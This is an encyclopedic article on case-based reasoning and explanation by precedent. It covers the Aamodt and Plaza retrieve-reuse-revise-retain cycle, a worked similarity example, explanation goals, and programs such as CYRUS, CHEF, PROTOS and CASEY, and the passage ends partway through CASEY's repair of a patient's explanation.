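# Case-based reasoning and explanation by precedent: the Aamodt and Plaza account and the systems that explain with past cases

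## How a past case can solve a problem and explain the answer

Case-based reasoning is a method in artificial intelligence for solving a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing its solution. Doctors reason this way when they treat a patient by recalling an earlier one with the same symptoms, and lawyers do when they argue from precedent. A program that uses the method can also show the user the past problem its answer came from, which researchers in the field have long considered one of the method's main attractions. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza gave the standard description of the method in 1994, as a cycle of four steps.

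A case is a stored record of a past problem with its solution and, in some systems, the reasons for that solution. The case base is the collection of cases a program can use, and the query is the new problem. The program compares the query with stored cases using a similarity measure, a rule or formula that scores how alike two cases are. The case with the highest score is the query's nearest neighbour. If the old solution does not quite fit, the program or its user changes it, a step called adaptation.

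Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, contrasts case-based reasoning with rule-based reasoning, in which a program chains general statements together to reach a conclusion. Experts often find it hard to state the rules such a program needs, but they will readily describe cases they have handled. Leake also distinguishes two uses of case-based reasoning. In interpretive case-based reasoning, a program classifies a new situation by comparing it with old ones, much as a tax lawyer argues for a client's home-office deduction by citing similar cases in which the authorities allowed it. In problem-solving case-based reasoning, a program adapts an old plan or design to new circumstances.

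### From reminding to retrieval

The idea came out of research on human memory. Roger Schank, a cognitive scientist at Yale, wanted to know why one experience reminds a person of another. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) gives the example of Legal Seafood, a Boston restaurant where customers paid before they ate. A person who later visits another restaurant with the same practice will think of Legal Seafood. Schank argued that this happens because people interpret a new restaurant with the same mental structures that hold their memories of old ones. He called these structures memory organization packets. The unusual payment practice reminds the person of the earlier visit, which they then use to predict what will happen next. Similarly, someone who knows McDonald's makes sense of a first trip to Burger King by thinking of it as McDonald's with a few differences.

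Janet Kolodner, one of Schank's doctoral students, turned the theory into a working program. Her *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory* (1980) describes CYRUS, which stored events in the lives of two American secretaries of state, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie. It sorted the events into categories such as diplomatic trips and state dinners. Each category held a description of what its events had in common and an index to individual events by what set them apart. If nearly all of Vance's diplomatic meetings were with foreign diplomats, the participants' occupation didn't help to find a particular meeting, but a meeting with someone in another occupation got its own index entry.

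Retrieval involved some guesswork. When a user asked whether Vance's wife had ever met Mrs Begin, CYRUS inferred that such a meeting would have been at a social occasion with a political side. It searched for one and answered that they had last met at a state dinner in Israel in January 1980. The program printed the inference above the answer, so a user could see where it had looked. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, include Kolodner's traces in their survey of explanations in case-based reasoning.

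CYRUS recalled and reported events but did not use them to solve new problems. Richter and Aamodt (2006), in *Case-based reasoning foundations*, credit Kolodner's work with leading to a range of systems that used specific experiences in problem solving and learning. They also distinguish case-based reasoning, which stays within one domain, from analogy in general, which typically carries a lesson from one domain to another.

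### Scoring how alike two cases are

Many programs find the nearest neighbour by plain arithmetic. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, use a standard form of the calculation:

similarity(X, Q) = Σ w · sim(X, Q) / Σ w

X is a past case, Q is the query, and the sums run over the features that describe them. For each feature, sim is a score from 0 to 1 for how similar X and Q are on that feature, and w is a weight for how much the feature matters. Dividing by the total of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1. A symbolic feature, whose values are categories such as types of meal, scores 1 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise. A numeric feature scores 1 − |difference| / range, where the range is the largest allowed value minus the smallest.

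The following example of the formula is invented, but its features come from the drink-driving problem that Bridge and Cummins studied. A driver has drunk 5 units of alcohol, weighs 80 kg and has eaten a full meal, and the task is to decide whether the driver is over the legal limit. The case base holds three people whose results are known. All three features have equal weight, and the range is 10 units for alcohol and 50 kg for body weight.

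| | Units | Weight | Meal | Outcome | Units score | Weight score | Meal score | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 5 | 80 kg | Full | ? | | | | |
| Case A | 7 | 75 kg | Full | Under | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Case B | 4 | 80 kg | Full | Under | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.967 |
| Case C | 9 | 75 kg | Full | Over | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.833 |

For case A, the 2-unit difference gives 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 and the 5 kg difference gives 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. The meals match, so the overall similarity is (0.8 + 0.9 + 1) / 3 = 0.90. Case B has the highest similarity, so it is the nearest neighbour. A program that copies the nearest neighbour's outcome will answer that the driver is under the limit. Other programs take a vote among several of the closest cases, weighting each by its similarity. With all three cases included, the total is 0.90 + 0.967 = 1.867 for "under" and 0.833 for "over",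 so the answer is the same. Case C is the nearest unlike neighbour, meaning the closest past case whose outcome differs from the one given for the query.

The formula contains judgements about the domain. With these ranges and equal weights, one unit of alcohol counts for as much as 5 kg of body weight, a ratio that comes from the designer's choices rather than from an experiment. (The ratio doesn't affect the ranking here, because B is at least as close to the driver as A on every feature, and A at least as close as C.) The equal-or-not rule for meals is also crude, because it makes a snack as different from an empty stomach as a full meal is. Bridge and Cummins suggest ordering the values from none through snack and lunch to full, and scoring by distance along that scale, which gives none and snack a similarity of 2/3, and none and lunch 1/3. The formula also ignores the direction of a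 difference, so a person who drank 6 units would get the same units score as one who drank 4, although the heavier drinker is more likely to be over the limit.

### Similar problems, similar solutions

Case-based reasoning relies on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions, which Leake lists as the first of its two tenets. The second is that the kinds of problem a program meets tend to recur; otherwise there would be little point in storing cases. López de Mántaras and colleagues (2005) say the first assumption holds in expectation for simple scenarios, which means on average, with room for exceptions.

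Among the drinkers, cases A and C differ only by 2 units of alcohol, so their similarity is (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.933. A is therefore more similar to C than to the driver, yet A was under the limit and C was over it. In any domain with two outcomes, very similar cases can end differently near the boundary between those outcomes. A high similarity score is weaker evidence near the boundary than far from it, and the score alone is not enough to tell how near the boundary is.

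The assumption also depends on what the cases record. Bridge and Cummins's data included gender and the length of time a person had been drinking. The invented example leaves out both, so the program would treat a driver who drank 5 units in one hour and a driver who drank them over six hours as the same query. If B is a poor guide for one of those drivers, the answer copied from B is unreliable, and so is any reassurance the driver takes from seeing B.

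### What a user may want explained

Leake argued in 1996 that cases would help people accept the results of AI systems. A rule-based program has to justify its conclusions by citing rules that users may not understand or believe, while a case-based program can show them what happened in past cases. Supporting an answer with a past case is called case-based explanation. The case shown to the user is the explanation case, which need not be the nearest neighbour.

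People who ask for an explanation can want quite different things, however. Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008), in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, list five goals, which Cassens and Aamodt had set out with Frode Sørmo in 2005:

- Transparency: showing how the system reached its answer.
- Justification: giving reasons to think the answer is right, whether or not the system used them.
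- Relevance: showing why a question the system asks is worth answering.
- Conceptualisation: making clear what the system's terms mean.
- Learning: teaching the user about the domain itself.

Sørmo and Cassens (2004), in *Explanation Goals in Case-Based Reasoning*, had already used such goals to identify limits on how a case can serve as an explanation. Such limits come up easily with the drinkers.

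If the program copies the nearest neighbour's outcome and shows the driver case B, the explanation is fairly transparent, because the answer came from B. But it doesn't show how the program picked B. One remedy is to display the similarity calculation as well. Lillehaug, Roth-Berghofer and Kofod-Petersen built a tool, described in *myEACBR*, that does this for a case base of dinners. For example, it breaks down a total similarity of 75% into 100% for who ate the dinner and 50% for its price. The same display for the driver would give 0.9 for alcohol, 1 for weight and 1 for the meal. A curious driver might then ask why a unit of alcohol should count for as much as 5 kg, which the breakdown doesn't explain. Rissland (2006) observed that few systems could explain their model of similarity or why it was the appropriate one.

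Case B is a weak justification because B drank less than the driver, who may worry that the fifth unit was one too many. Case A may persuade better, because A drank more than the driver, weighs less and was still under the limit. But a program that copies the nearest neighbour never used A, so an explanation that shows A would have little faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. If a program that lets all three cases vote showed the driver the same screen, the explanation would be more faithful because A contributed to the answer, though it would omit C's opposing vote.

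Whether transparency or justification matters more depends on the user. Lillehaug and colleagues associate transparency mostly with experts, who may need to check a system for faults, and justification with everyone else. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues argue that justification is often preferable, since a bare trace of the reasoning can be insufficient or even counterproductive. The two goals can overlap, however. In CREEK, a case-based system that they tried out in a hospital setting, a user can see that the program treats 10:02 and 10:40 as 95% similar because the times in its cases run from 9:50 to 16:10. They classify this as justification, but it could also count as transparency, since the user sees a step in the calculation.

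Relevance comes up when the program asks a question, such as what the driver has eaten. McSherry (2005), writing about recommender systems, which suggest products to customers, explains a question's relevance by its ability to discriminate between competing cases. The meal question does not discriminate between the cases here, because all three people in the case base ate a full meal. If the driver had eaten nothing, every similarity would drop by a third of a point, to 0.567 for A, 0.633 for B and 0.5 for C. B would still be the nearest neighbour and the program would still answer "under", even though the case base contains no one who drank on an empty stomach. Food does matter to the real problem, so the fault is in the case base, and showing the driver B would not reveal it.

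The three cases also contain no definition of a unit of alcohol and no explanation of what the legal limit measures, so conceptualisation needs knowledge from outside the cases. Lillehaug and colleagues drew theirs from reference works, including Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, while CREEK has a built-in network of concepts that the user can browse.

For learning, the most useful case may be one with the opposite outcome. *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* argues that users can learn from similar cases that ended differently, because the features that don't match explain the difference, provided that the data are not noisy. Case C is the obvious candidate, but it differs from the driver in both alcohol and weight, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Comparing A with C is more instructive, although neither is the nearest neighbour. They match on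 weight and meal, which suggests that a 75 kg person who has had a full meal goes over the limit somewhere between 7 and 9 units, if nothing important is missing from the records.

Few experiments have tested how well these displays work on people, despite the field's confidence in cases. Gates and Leake categorised sixteen projects on explaining case-based systems and found human-subject studies in only five.

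## The Aamodt and Plaza account: four steps and the explanations inside them

When Aamodt and Plaza wrote their account, case-based reasoning was spreading from the United States to Europe. The first European workshop on the subject took place in Germany in November 1993 and drew about 120 people. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, surveyed existing programs and proposed a common framework for describing them, which they hoped would favour none of the field's schools. The framework presents case-based reasoning both as a cycle of four steps and as a hierarchy of smaller tasks. All four steps involve explanations, but nearly all are for the program's own use. Aamodt and Plaza say very little about showing a past case to a user to justify an answer.

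Aamodt and Plaza use "problem solving" in a wide sense. In one of their examples, a drilling engineer who has been through two blow-outs recognises the same combination of measurements and avoids repeating an earlier mistake. In another, a financial consultant remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing a loan. Problem solving also includes interpreting a situation and justifying or criticising a solution that the user proposes. HYPO, a legal program of the period, used precedents to build arguments for both parties instead of producing a single answer. The definition therefore covers programs whose output is an explanation, although most of the 1994 account concerns programs that produce a diagnosis, a plan or a classification.

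### The cycle

The four steps are retrieve, reuse, revise and retain, which Aamodt and Plaza suggest remembering as "the four REs". Each step passes its result to the next.

| Step | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The query and the case base | The program looks for the past case or cases most similar to the query | One or more retrieved cases |
| Reuse | The query and the retrieved case | The program copies or adapts the old solution | The query with a suggested solution |
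| Revise | The query with its suggested solution | A person or a simulation tests the solution, and the program or the user repairs it if it fails | A tested case with a confirmed solution |
| Retain | The tested case | The program stores whatever may be useful later | A new case in the case base, or changes to existing ones |

In a medical program, the query might be a patient's symptoms. The program retrieves the record of an earlier patient with similar symptoms and proposes the same diagnosis and treatment. Doctors then try the treatment, but it may take from a few hours to several months to see whether it worked. The program can store the new case in the meantime, as long as it marks the solution as untested. Once the result is known, the program can use the case for the next patient, so it learns as a by-product of solving problems.

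Aamodt and Plaza place general knowledge, meaning knowledge about the domain as a whole, at the centre of the cycle. For the medical program, this could be a model of anatomy together with the causal links between states of disease, or a set of rules. Some programs have almost no general knowledge, while others use it at every step. The amount a program has limits what it can explain. A program with only past cases and a similarity formula can report that two patients differ in blood pressure, but it cannot work out whether the difference matters.

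Each step breaks down into tasks, and many tasks have alternative methods. Aamodt and Plaza intended their list of tasks to be complete at this level of detail, but not their list of methods.

### Retrieve

Retrieval consists of identifying features, initially matching, searching and selecting. (Aamodt and Plaza put the search before the initial match in one passage and after it in another, and they discuss the two together.)

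Identifying features can be as simple as reading the description of the query. Knowledge-intensive programs also filter out irrelevant details, infer features that the user didn't enter and check that the values make sense in context. A program can ignore a feature it does not recognise or ask the user about it. PROTOS, a classification program that Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter built, asks the user to explain how the feature relates to concepts already in its network. This is the reverse of case-based explanation, in which the program explains its answer to the user. A user of a drink-driving program that worked like PROTOS might enter "kebab" under meals. If the user then explained that a kebab is a kind of full meal, the program could match the query with cases A, B and C.

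The initial match produces a set of plausible candidates. To find them, a program can follow direct pointers from features to cases, search an index such as the one in CYRUS, or search its general knowledge. It also needs to judge similarity, and Aamodt and Plaza's diagram of tasks lists "calculate similarity" and "explain similarity" as separate methods. The arithmetic for the drinkers is an example of the first. To explain a similarity, a program needs enough general knowledge to give a reason why two cases match and to judge how strong the match is. For example, if its knowledge included the fact that food slows the absorption of alcohol, it could treat lunch and a full meal as similar because both have that effect.

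Knowledge-light programs, which only calculate, have an advantage where general knowledge is very hard or impossible to obtain. Aamodt and Plaza note that these programs may still contain a good deal of implicit knowledge, as the drink-driving formula does in its ranges and weights.

Selection picks the best of the candidates. In a knowledge-intensive program, this usually means trying to explain why features that aren't identical still match. The program may also work out what else should be true of the query if a candidate is a good match, then check those expectations against its own knowledge or ask the user to confirm them. It chooses the case whose similarity to the query it can explain best. A different explanation could therefore lead it to a different case with a different solution.

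### Reuse

In simple classification, the program reuses a retrieved case by ignoring its differences from the query and copying its class to the query. Aamodt and Plaza call this a trivial type of reuse, but it weakens the explanation, because a program that copies B's outcome does not check whether the driver's extra unit of alcohol matters.

Other programs have to adapt the old solution, and Aamodt and Plaza distinguish two ways of doing so. Transformational reuse changes the old solution itself. The program applies whichever of its operators fit, and it can organise them by the kinds of difference that arise between old and new problems. Derivational reuse applies the method that produced the old solution to the new problem. The case therefore has to record the steps of the earlier problem-solving, the reasons for them, the alternatives and the attempts that failed. The program tries the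 successful steps first and avoids the ones that failed.

CHEF, a program that Kristian Hammond built to create Szechwan recipes, uses transformational reuse. In *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (2006), López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues describe how CHEF handles a request for a dish with chicken and snow peas. It retrieves a recipe for beef and broccoli, replaces the beef with chicken and the broccoli with snow peas, and adds a step for skinning the chicken. A derivational program would have stored the decisions behind the beef recipe, such as why to stir-fry, and would work through them again with the new ingredients.

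Transformational reuse can also adapt explanations. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stores a causal explanation of each patient's condition and uses rules to adapt a past patient's explanation to a new patient.

Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006), in *Case-based planning*, note that transformational reuse suits situations in which only the finished plans survive, with no record of how they were made. Derivational reuse needs richer records, but those records contain reasons that a program could later show to a user. Cox and colleagues also discuss whether reuse saves time. Nebel and Koehler had proved that adapting an old plan is harder than planning from scratch, but experiments with derivational programs had found adaptation to be faster. Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau resolved the apparent contradiction in 2002: the proof applies to programs that must keep as much of the old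 plan as possible, which derivational reuse does not have to do. This freedom can also make the old case a poorer explanation of the new plan, because the two may have little in common.

### Revise

Revision begins with evaluating the suggested solution. This often happens outside the program, when someone tries the solution in the real world or a teacher judges it. CHEF instead tests each recipe on an internal model of cooking. If the solution fails, the program or the user has to repair it. Aamodt and Plaza regard CHEF as the best example of a program that uses explanation to repair solutions.

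A failed plan usually has several possible repairs. Hammond, in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail*, argues that a detailed description of what caused the failure can be used to choose between them. Take a recipe that stir-fries beef and broccoli together, and suppose that the broccoli comes out soggy. The repair then has four stages:

1. Explain the failure. The beef gives off water as it fries, and the broccoli goes soggy because it cooks in that water.
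2. Use the explanation to find a general repair strategy. A side effect of cooking one ingredient spoils another in the same step, so a suitable strategy is to separate them.
3. Apply the strategy to the recipe. The cook now fries the beef alone, takes it out, fries the broccoli and puts the beef back.
4. Store the repaired recipe, together with a record of the failure.

If the program had only the fact that the broccoli was soggy, a shorter cooking time might seem an equally sensible repair. The causal explanation makes that repair less plausible, because the water would still be in the wok.

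The explanation is also useful for later recipes. Hammond's *CHEF* describes a memory that indexes successful plans by the goals they satisfy and the problems they avoid, and failures by the features that predict them. In the broccoli example, the predictive features would be stir-frying, meat and a vegetable that should stay crisp. A later request for stir-fried chicken and snow peas has the same features, so the program can predict soggy snow peas and look for a recipe that avoids the problem. The repaired beef and broccoli recipe is one such recipe, even though the request includes neither beef nor broccoli. *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (Hammond, 1986) contrasts this approach with that of programs that create a plan first and debug it afterwards.

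### Retain

In the last step, the program extracts what is worth keeping, indexes it and integrates it into its existing knowledge. The simplest option is to keep only the problem and its solution. A program can also keep an explanation of why the solution is right, a record of the method that produced it or an account of what went wrong. CASEY and CREEK keep explanations and reuse them when they modify later solutions. When CASEY looks for states that account for a new patient's symptoms, it starts from the old explanation, which is faster than searching its whole model of heart failure.

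Stored explanations can also affect which cases a program finds in future. CASEY indexes each patient's case mainly by the causal states that explained the symptoms, and only secondarily by the symptoms. Two patients with different symptoms but the same underlying cause can therefore count as similar. A doctor who saw only the earlier patient's symptoms might not understand why the program chose that case.

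Integration includes adjusting the indexes after each success or failure. The program strengthens the link between a feature and a case if the feature led it to a useful case, and weakens the link if the case was unhelpful. This should improve retrieval, but the same query may have a different nearest neighbour a month later. A user who asked why would need an explanation of the adjusted links as well as the new case. As a final check, the program can solve the original problem again to see whether it now behaves as it should.

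### Explanations for the program and for the user

In the 1994 account, users mostly supply knowledge by explaining unfamiliar features, confirming expectations or judging solutions. Aamodt and Plaza come closest to case-based explanation when they discuss help-desk systems, which retrieve cases and present them as "information chunks for the user" without reasoning from them. They think these systems could be a first step towards fuller case-based systems. They also expect people to browse cases for themselves, and this to increase interest in computer-aided teaching. Neither remark describes a program that reaches an answer and then shows a past case to support it.

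The omission may be a matter of scope. Aamodt and Plaza write that they put less emphasis on the advantages of case-based reasoning over rule-based systems because earlier overviews had covered them very well. Two years later, Leake discussed those advantages in *CBR in Context* and included user acceptance among five problems that case-based reasoning can ease. Leake wrote that past cases can provide "compelling support for the system's conclusions", but cited no experiment on whether users find them compelling.

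Leake's claim combines transparency with justification, because the past case is both the source of the answer and evidence that the answer worked before. But it doesn't explain why the past case is a good guide to the query. Suppose a cook asks CHEF why a new recipe takes the chicken out of the wok halfway through. The beef and broccoli recipe does the same with its beef, so showing it would prove there is a precedent. The explanation from the original repair would tell the cook why: meat gives off water that makes the vegetables soggy. That explanation would also be faithful, because the program used it to choose the repair.

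Users may not understand or accept these internal explanations, however, because they are chains of general statements. Leake made the same complaint about rule-based programs. Most cooks could follow an account of how water from meat affects vegetables, but a causal account of heart failure is much harder to check. The case of a past patient who recovered is easier to understand, although the recovery may have had a different cause. A past case also becomes less convincing when the program adapts it, since the beef recipe contains no precedent for skinning a chicken.

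### Five kinds of method

How much a past case can explain depends on what it contains, and this varied widely among the programs of the time. Aamodt and Plaza use "case-based reasoning" as a general name for five kinds of method:

- Exemplar-based reasoning defines a concept by its examples. The task is to classify the query, and the class of the most similar past case becomes the answer, with no adaptation.
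- Instance-based reasoning is a version of this that makes up for a lack of general knowledge with a large number of cases. Each case is usually a simple feature vector, which is a list of values, and the program learns without help from a user.
- Memory-based reasoning treats the case base as a large memory and concentrates on how to organise and search it, often with many processors working in parallel. López de Mántaras and colleagues describe a program of this kind by Stanfill and Waltz, which worked out how to pronounce English words from thousands of correctly pronounced examples.
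- Case-based reasoning in the typical sense uses cases with rich information and some internal structure. It can adapt old solutions, and it makes some use of general knowledge.
- Analogy-based reasoning is sometimes another name for typical case-based reasoning, but it often means solving a problem with a case from a different domain. Much of the research concerns how to map the solution of the old problem onto the new one.

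Aamodt and Plaza add that they would not call a feature vector with a class attached a typical case. By that standard, the drink-driving table contains no typical cases. B's row does not record why B was under the limit. A typical case might include a causal account of how quickly B's body absorbed the alcohol and how far B's weight diluted it. A program could use that account to work out what the driver's extra unit would change.

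López de Mántaras and colleagues argue that relations between the parts of a situation are central to how people judge similarity, so programs that use feature vectors are unlikely to be good models of human thinking. If they are right, the case that a formula scores as nearest may not seem especially similar to a person.

The content of a case matters most in systems that only retrieve and display past cases. These systems leave the user to decide whether a case is relevant, whether any difference changes the outcome and whether the old solution will work. In the 1994 scheme, those decisions are part of selection, adaptation and evaluation. Leake reports that the difficulty of adaptation led many developers to drop it and build "retrieve and propose" systems, which rely on the user to adapt and evaluate the solutions. Many of these systems were successful.

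They probably succeed partly because of who uses them. Aamodt and Plaza describe a case-based program that helped staff at General Dynamics' shipbuilding division select and adjust valves for ships' pipelines. An engineer who saw an old valve problem could probably judge whether its solution would fit the new one. A driver who doesn't know how alcohol, body weight and food interact would find it much harder to judge whether B is relevant, and a bare feature vector doesn't help.

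### Later changes to the cycle

The four steps became the standard way to organise the field. López de Mántaras and colleagues, including Aamodt and Leake, structured their 2006 review around the steps and called the cycle the classic model. They also reported doubts about how programs had carried out the steps.

Many programs retrieved the most similar case on the assumption that it would be the most useful. Smyth and Keane argued that the most similar case may be impossible to adapt, so their program assesses how easy each candidate will be to adapt before choosing one. In recommender systems, the most similar products are often so alike that the customer has little choice, so some researchers made programs look for variety as well.

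Explanation was another reason to look beyond similarity. The review has a section on explanation-oriented retrieval, in which the program finds its answer from the nearest neighbours and then searches again for a case that explains the answer well. Aamodt and Plaza had barely discussed showing cases to users, but by then it had become a separate research problem. Like case A for the driver, a case from the second search may be persuasive even though it played no part in producing the answer.

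Experience with large case bases changed the last step too. Aamodt and Plaza had a program learn from every problem it solved. But each new case slows retrieval, and as the case base grows, new cases are more likely to overlap with old ones and save less adaptation. Smyth and Cunningham showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the case base eventually reaches a size beyond which adding cases makes the program slower overall. Deleting cases at random can work well for programs that use them only to save time. Many case-based programs, though, would lose the ability to solve some problems, so Smyth and Keane developed ways to identify the cases most important to keep.

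Deleting cases could weaken explanations, because a case that is redundant for solving problems may still be the best one to show. Drinkers A and B both lead to the answer "under", so a program might delete A to save space and lose the case most likely to reassure the driver.

Reinartz and colleagues extended the cycle in 2001 to handle this upkeep. They added a review step, which monitors the quality of the program's knowledge, and a restore step, which corrects it. Eisenstadt and Althoff (2019), in *Overview of the 4R CBR Cycle Modifications*, compare this six-step version with five other modifications. One of the five adds a step that divides the case base into smaller ones, and another replaces retrieval with logical reasoning. Eisenstadt and Althoff also note that some applications use only part of the original cycle, such as retrieve and reuse.

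Of the six modifications, only the one for coTag, a program that helps programmers find similar passages of source code using tags, has an explicit explanation feature. It replaces the reuse step with Explain, which shows the user how the program assessed similarity. It replaces revise with Customise, which lets the user correct the similarity measure and keeps the correction for later searches. Eisenstadt and Althoff consider the design specific to software development, but it partly provides what Rissland found missing from most systems in 2006, because users can inspect and change the model of similarity.

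The original cycle is still in use. In *Challenges and Support Potentials in the Development of Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, Grewenig, Zeyen and colleagues (2026) map ten stages of application development onto it, and they treat explaining solutions as a separate stage. They also asked researchers and developers how difficult development is for domain experts with no experience of knowledge engineering. Of the 22 people who replied, 16 were academic researchers. Respondents most often rated capturing adaptation knowledge as difficult (77%), followed by designing similarity measures (68%). Half rated explaining recommendations to end users as difficult. Grewenig and colleagues also found that existing software gives developers relatively little help with adaptation, which many had abandoned by 1996 in favour of retrieve-and-propose systems.

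## PROTOS, CASEY and CREEK: explanations built from domain knowledge

Many developers left adaptation to the user, but others tried to give their programs enough knowledge to work out whether and why a past case applied. Three such programs are PROTOS, which classifies hearing disorders; CASEY, which diagnoses heart failure; and CREEK, a general framework that researchers tried out in a hospital. All three are knowledge-intensive, meaning that they keep an explicit model of the domain alongside their cases.

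The models come from different sources. PROTOS builds its model from information an expert provides while working through cases with it. CASEY reuses the model from an existing diagnostic program. CREEK's developers write an initial model by hand before the program processes its first problem.

### PROTOS: a chain of relations between two patients

Bareiss and Porter built PROTOS at the University of Texas at Austin, where Porter's group was studying how programs can learn categories. Most such programs formed general definitions from examples. In *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, Porter, Bareiss and Holte argue that this approach is largely ineffective when the theory of a domain is weak or intractable. The alternative is to keep the examples and compare new problems with them, which requires a way to judge similarity and a way to index the examples.

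Aamodt and Plaza connect this approach with Wittgenstein's observation that natural concepts such as chair and bird can't be usefully defined by necessary and sufficient features. The same can be true of disorders, since two patients may share a diagnosis but few symptoms. A program that stores both cases can recognise later patients who resemble either one.

PROTOS uses three kinds of link to find cases:

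- A reminding points from a feature to a category or a case.
- An exemplar link points from a category to one of its cases. PROTOS sorts the cases in each category by prototypicality, which is how typical they are of it.
- A difference link points from a case to a neighbour that differs from it in only one or a few features, and records what those features are.

The categories and features also belong to a semantic network, a web of concepts joined by named relations such as "is a kind of" or "causes". PROTOS uses the network to explain why two different features match.

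The following example uses invented patients but follows the steps of PROTOS. The query case is a 58-year-old sawmill worker whose hearing is worst around 4 kHz and better at 8 kHz. This dip is a typical sign of damage from loud noise, whereas age-related hearing loss usually worsens steadily as the pitch rises.

1. PROTOS follows the remindings from the patient's features. The dip points to noise-induced hearing loss, and the patient's age points to age-related loss. Most of the other features also point to noise, so PROTOS tries that category first.
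2. It follows an exemplar link to the most prototypical case in the category, a foundry worker with the same dip.
3. It compares the two patients. The dips match exactly, but the jobs don't, so PROTOS searches the semantic network for a connection. It finds that sawmill work and foundry work both involve prolonged loud noise, and that prolonged loud noise damages the inner ear. It therefore accepts the two jobs as a match.
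4. It judges whether the match as a whole is strong enough. Suppose that the sawmill worker hears much worse with the left ear than the right, while the foundry worker's ears were equally bad. PROTOS can follow a difference link to a hunter who had the same dip but also heard worse on the left.
5. It proposes the hunter's diagnosis, which is noise-induced hearing loss.

The hunter's case could help an audiologist even if the diagnosis was obvious. Rifle fire does more harm to the ear nearer the muzzle, which is the left ear for a right-handed shooter. After seeing the hunter's record, the audiologist might think to ask whether the sawmill worker also shoots.

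The chain of relations in step 3 is highly faithful because PROTOS used it to decide that the patients matched. It is also specific to one diagnosis. If the question were about lung disease, the type of dust in a sawmill would matter, but the noise would not. PROTOS records how important each feature of a stored case was to that case's solution, so the same feature can matter a lot in one case and little in another.

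An audiologist can challenge a chain of relations more easily than a score of 0.9. The chain in this example assumes that anyone who works in a sawmill hears the noise, which would be wrong for a worker who had worn good ear protection for thirty years. If the network contained nothing about ear protection, PROTOS would still accept the match, but the audiologist could see where the explanation went wrong.

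### What PROTOS learns from the expert

PROTOS acquires all its general knowledge gradually, by asking competent users about unfamiliar features. If a user explains that playing the trombone in an orchestra involves prolonged loud sound, PROTOS can match a trombonist with the foundry worker and reuse that relation for later patients.

This spreads the work of building the domain model over the program's working life. Nobody has to write down a theory of hearing before the first patient arrives, and the expert explains only what comes up in the cases. But the expert must be willing to keep answering questions, and mistakes can spread. If a trainee entered a blockage of earwax as a kind of inner-ear damage, PROTOS could use that relation to match patients the trainee had never seen, and a later user would see a plausible chain of relations with one false link.

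PROTOS also decides whether to store each new patient's case. If the patient differs only slightly from an existing case, PROTOS may discard the new case or merge the two using the network. For example, it might replace the sawmill worker and the foundry worker with a single case whose occupation is "noisy industrial work". Aamodt and Plaza note that such generalisation requires great caution under the theory behind PROTOS. Merging weakens case-based explanation because a merged case no longer records a real patient and can't serve as a precedent in the same way.

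PROTOS did well when researchers evaluated it on clinical audiology. That result is evidence that its classifications were accurate and, indirectly, that the matches behind them were sound. Finding out whether the chains of relations helped audiologists spot its mistakes would take a separate experiment with audiologists.

### CASEY: one patient's explanation repaired for another

In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs. Many diseases can cause it, and the body responds to all of them in similar ways, for example by raising the pressure of the blood that enters the heart. Patients with different diseases can therefore have similar symptoms. The Heart Failure program, which William Long and colleagues developed at MIT, diagnosed such patients with a causal model of the cardiovascular system. The model linked diseases to physiological states, and those states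 to findings a doctor can observe.

Causal models of this kind are detailed but slow. Phyllis Koton, then a doctoral student at MIT, designed CASEY to avoid repeating the work for every patient. It copies the explanation of a similar past patient and repairs the copy to fit the new one. In *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning*, Koton (1988) also wanted to correct a weakness of case-based programs. A program without a causal model transfers the old solution and "hopes for the best", since only coincidence would justify believing that the solution is valid for the new problem.

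Koton illustrates the method with two patients, Mary and Oprah, whose details came from a doctor. Mary is the past patient and Oprah is the query. Both have unstable angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), breathlessness on exertion and the same type of heart murmur. CASEY compares all of the roughly 40 features in a full record, giving more weight to those that played a part in the causal explanations of similar past patients.

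Mary and Oprah differ in ten features, including these eight:

| Finding | Mary | Oprah | Used in Mary's explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 67 | 77 | No |
| Heart rate | 99 | 84 | No |
| Temperature | 98.7 °F | 98.6 °F | No |
| Appearance | Sweating and anxious | No apparent distress | Yes |
| Pulse | Normal | Slow-rising | No |
| Second heart sound | Single | Soft aortic component | Yes |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | Left ventricular strain | Left ventricular hypertrophy | Yes |
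| Enlargement of the heart on X-ray | General | Left ventricle only | Yes |

CASEY checks whether these differences matter. A difference is insignificant if it doesn't affect the old explanation, as with the two temperatures, which are both normal. A difference is repairable if CASEY can change part of the old explanation to fit the new patient's findings. Any other difference rules out the match.

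The ECG is a repairable difference. Part of Mary's explanation is a chain of three items: long-standing high pressure in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, causes hypertrophy, a thickening of its muscle, which in turn produces a strain pattern on the ECG. Oprah's ECG does not have the strain pattern, so CASEY can't simply copy the chain. Instead, it does the following:

1. It searches the causal model for other findings that are evidence of hypertrophy.
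2. It checks whether Oprah has any of them, and finds two: a different ECG pattern that indicates hypertrophy, and an enlarged left ventricle on the X-ray.
3. It concludes that hypertrophy can stay in the explanation.
4. On a copy of Mary's explanation, it removes the strain pattern and adds Oprah's two findings as evidence.

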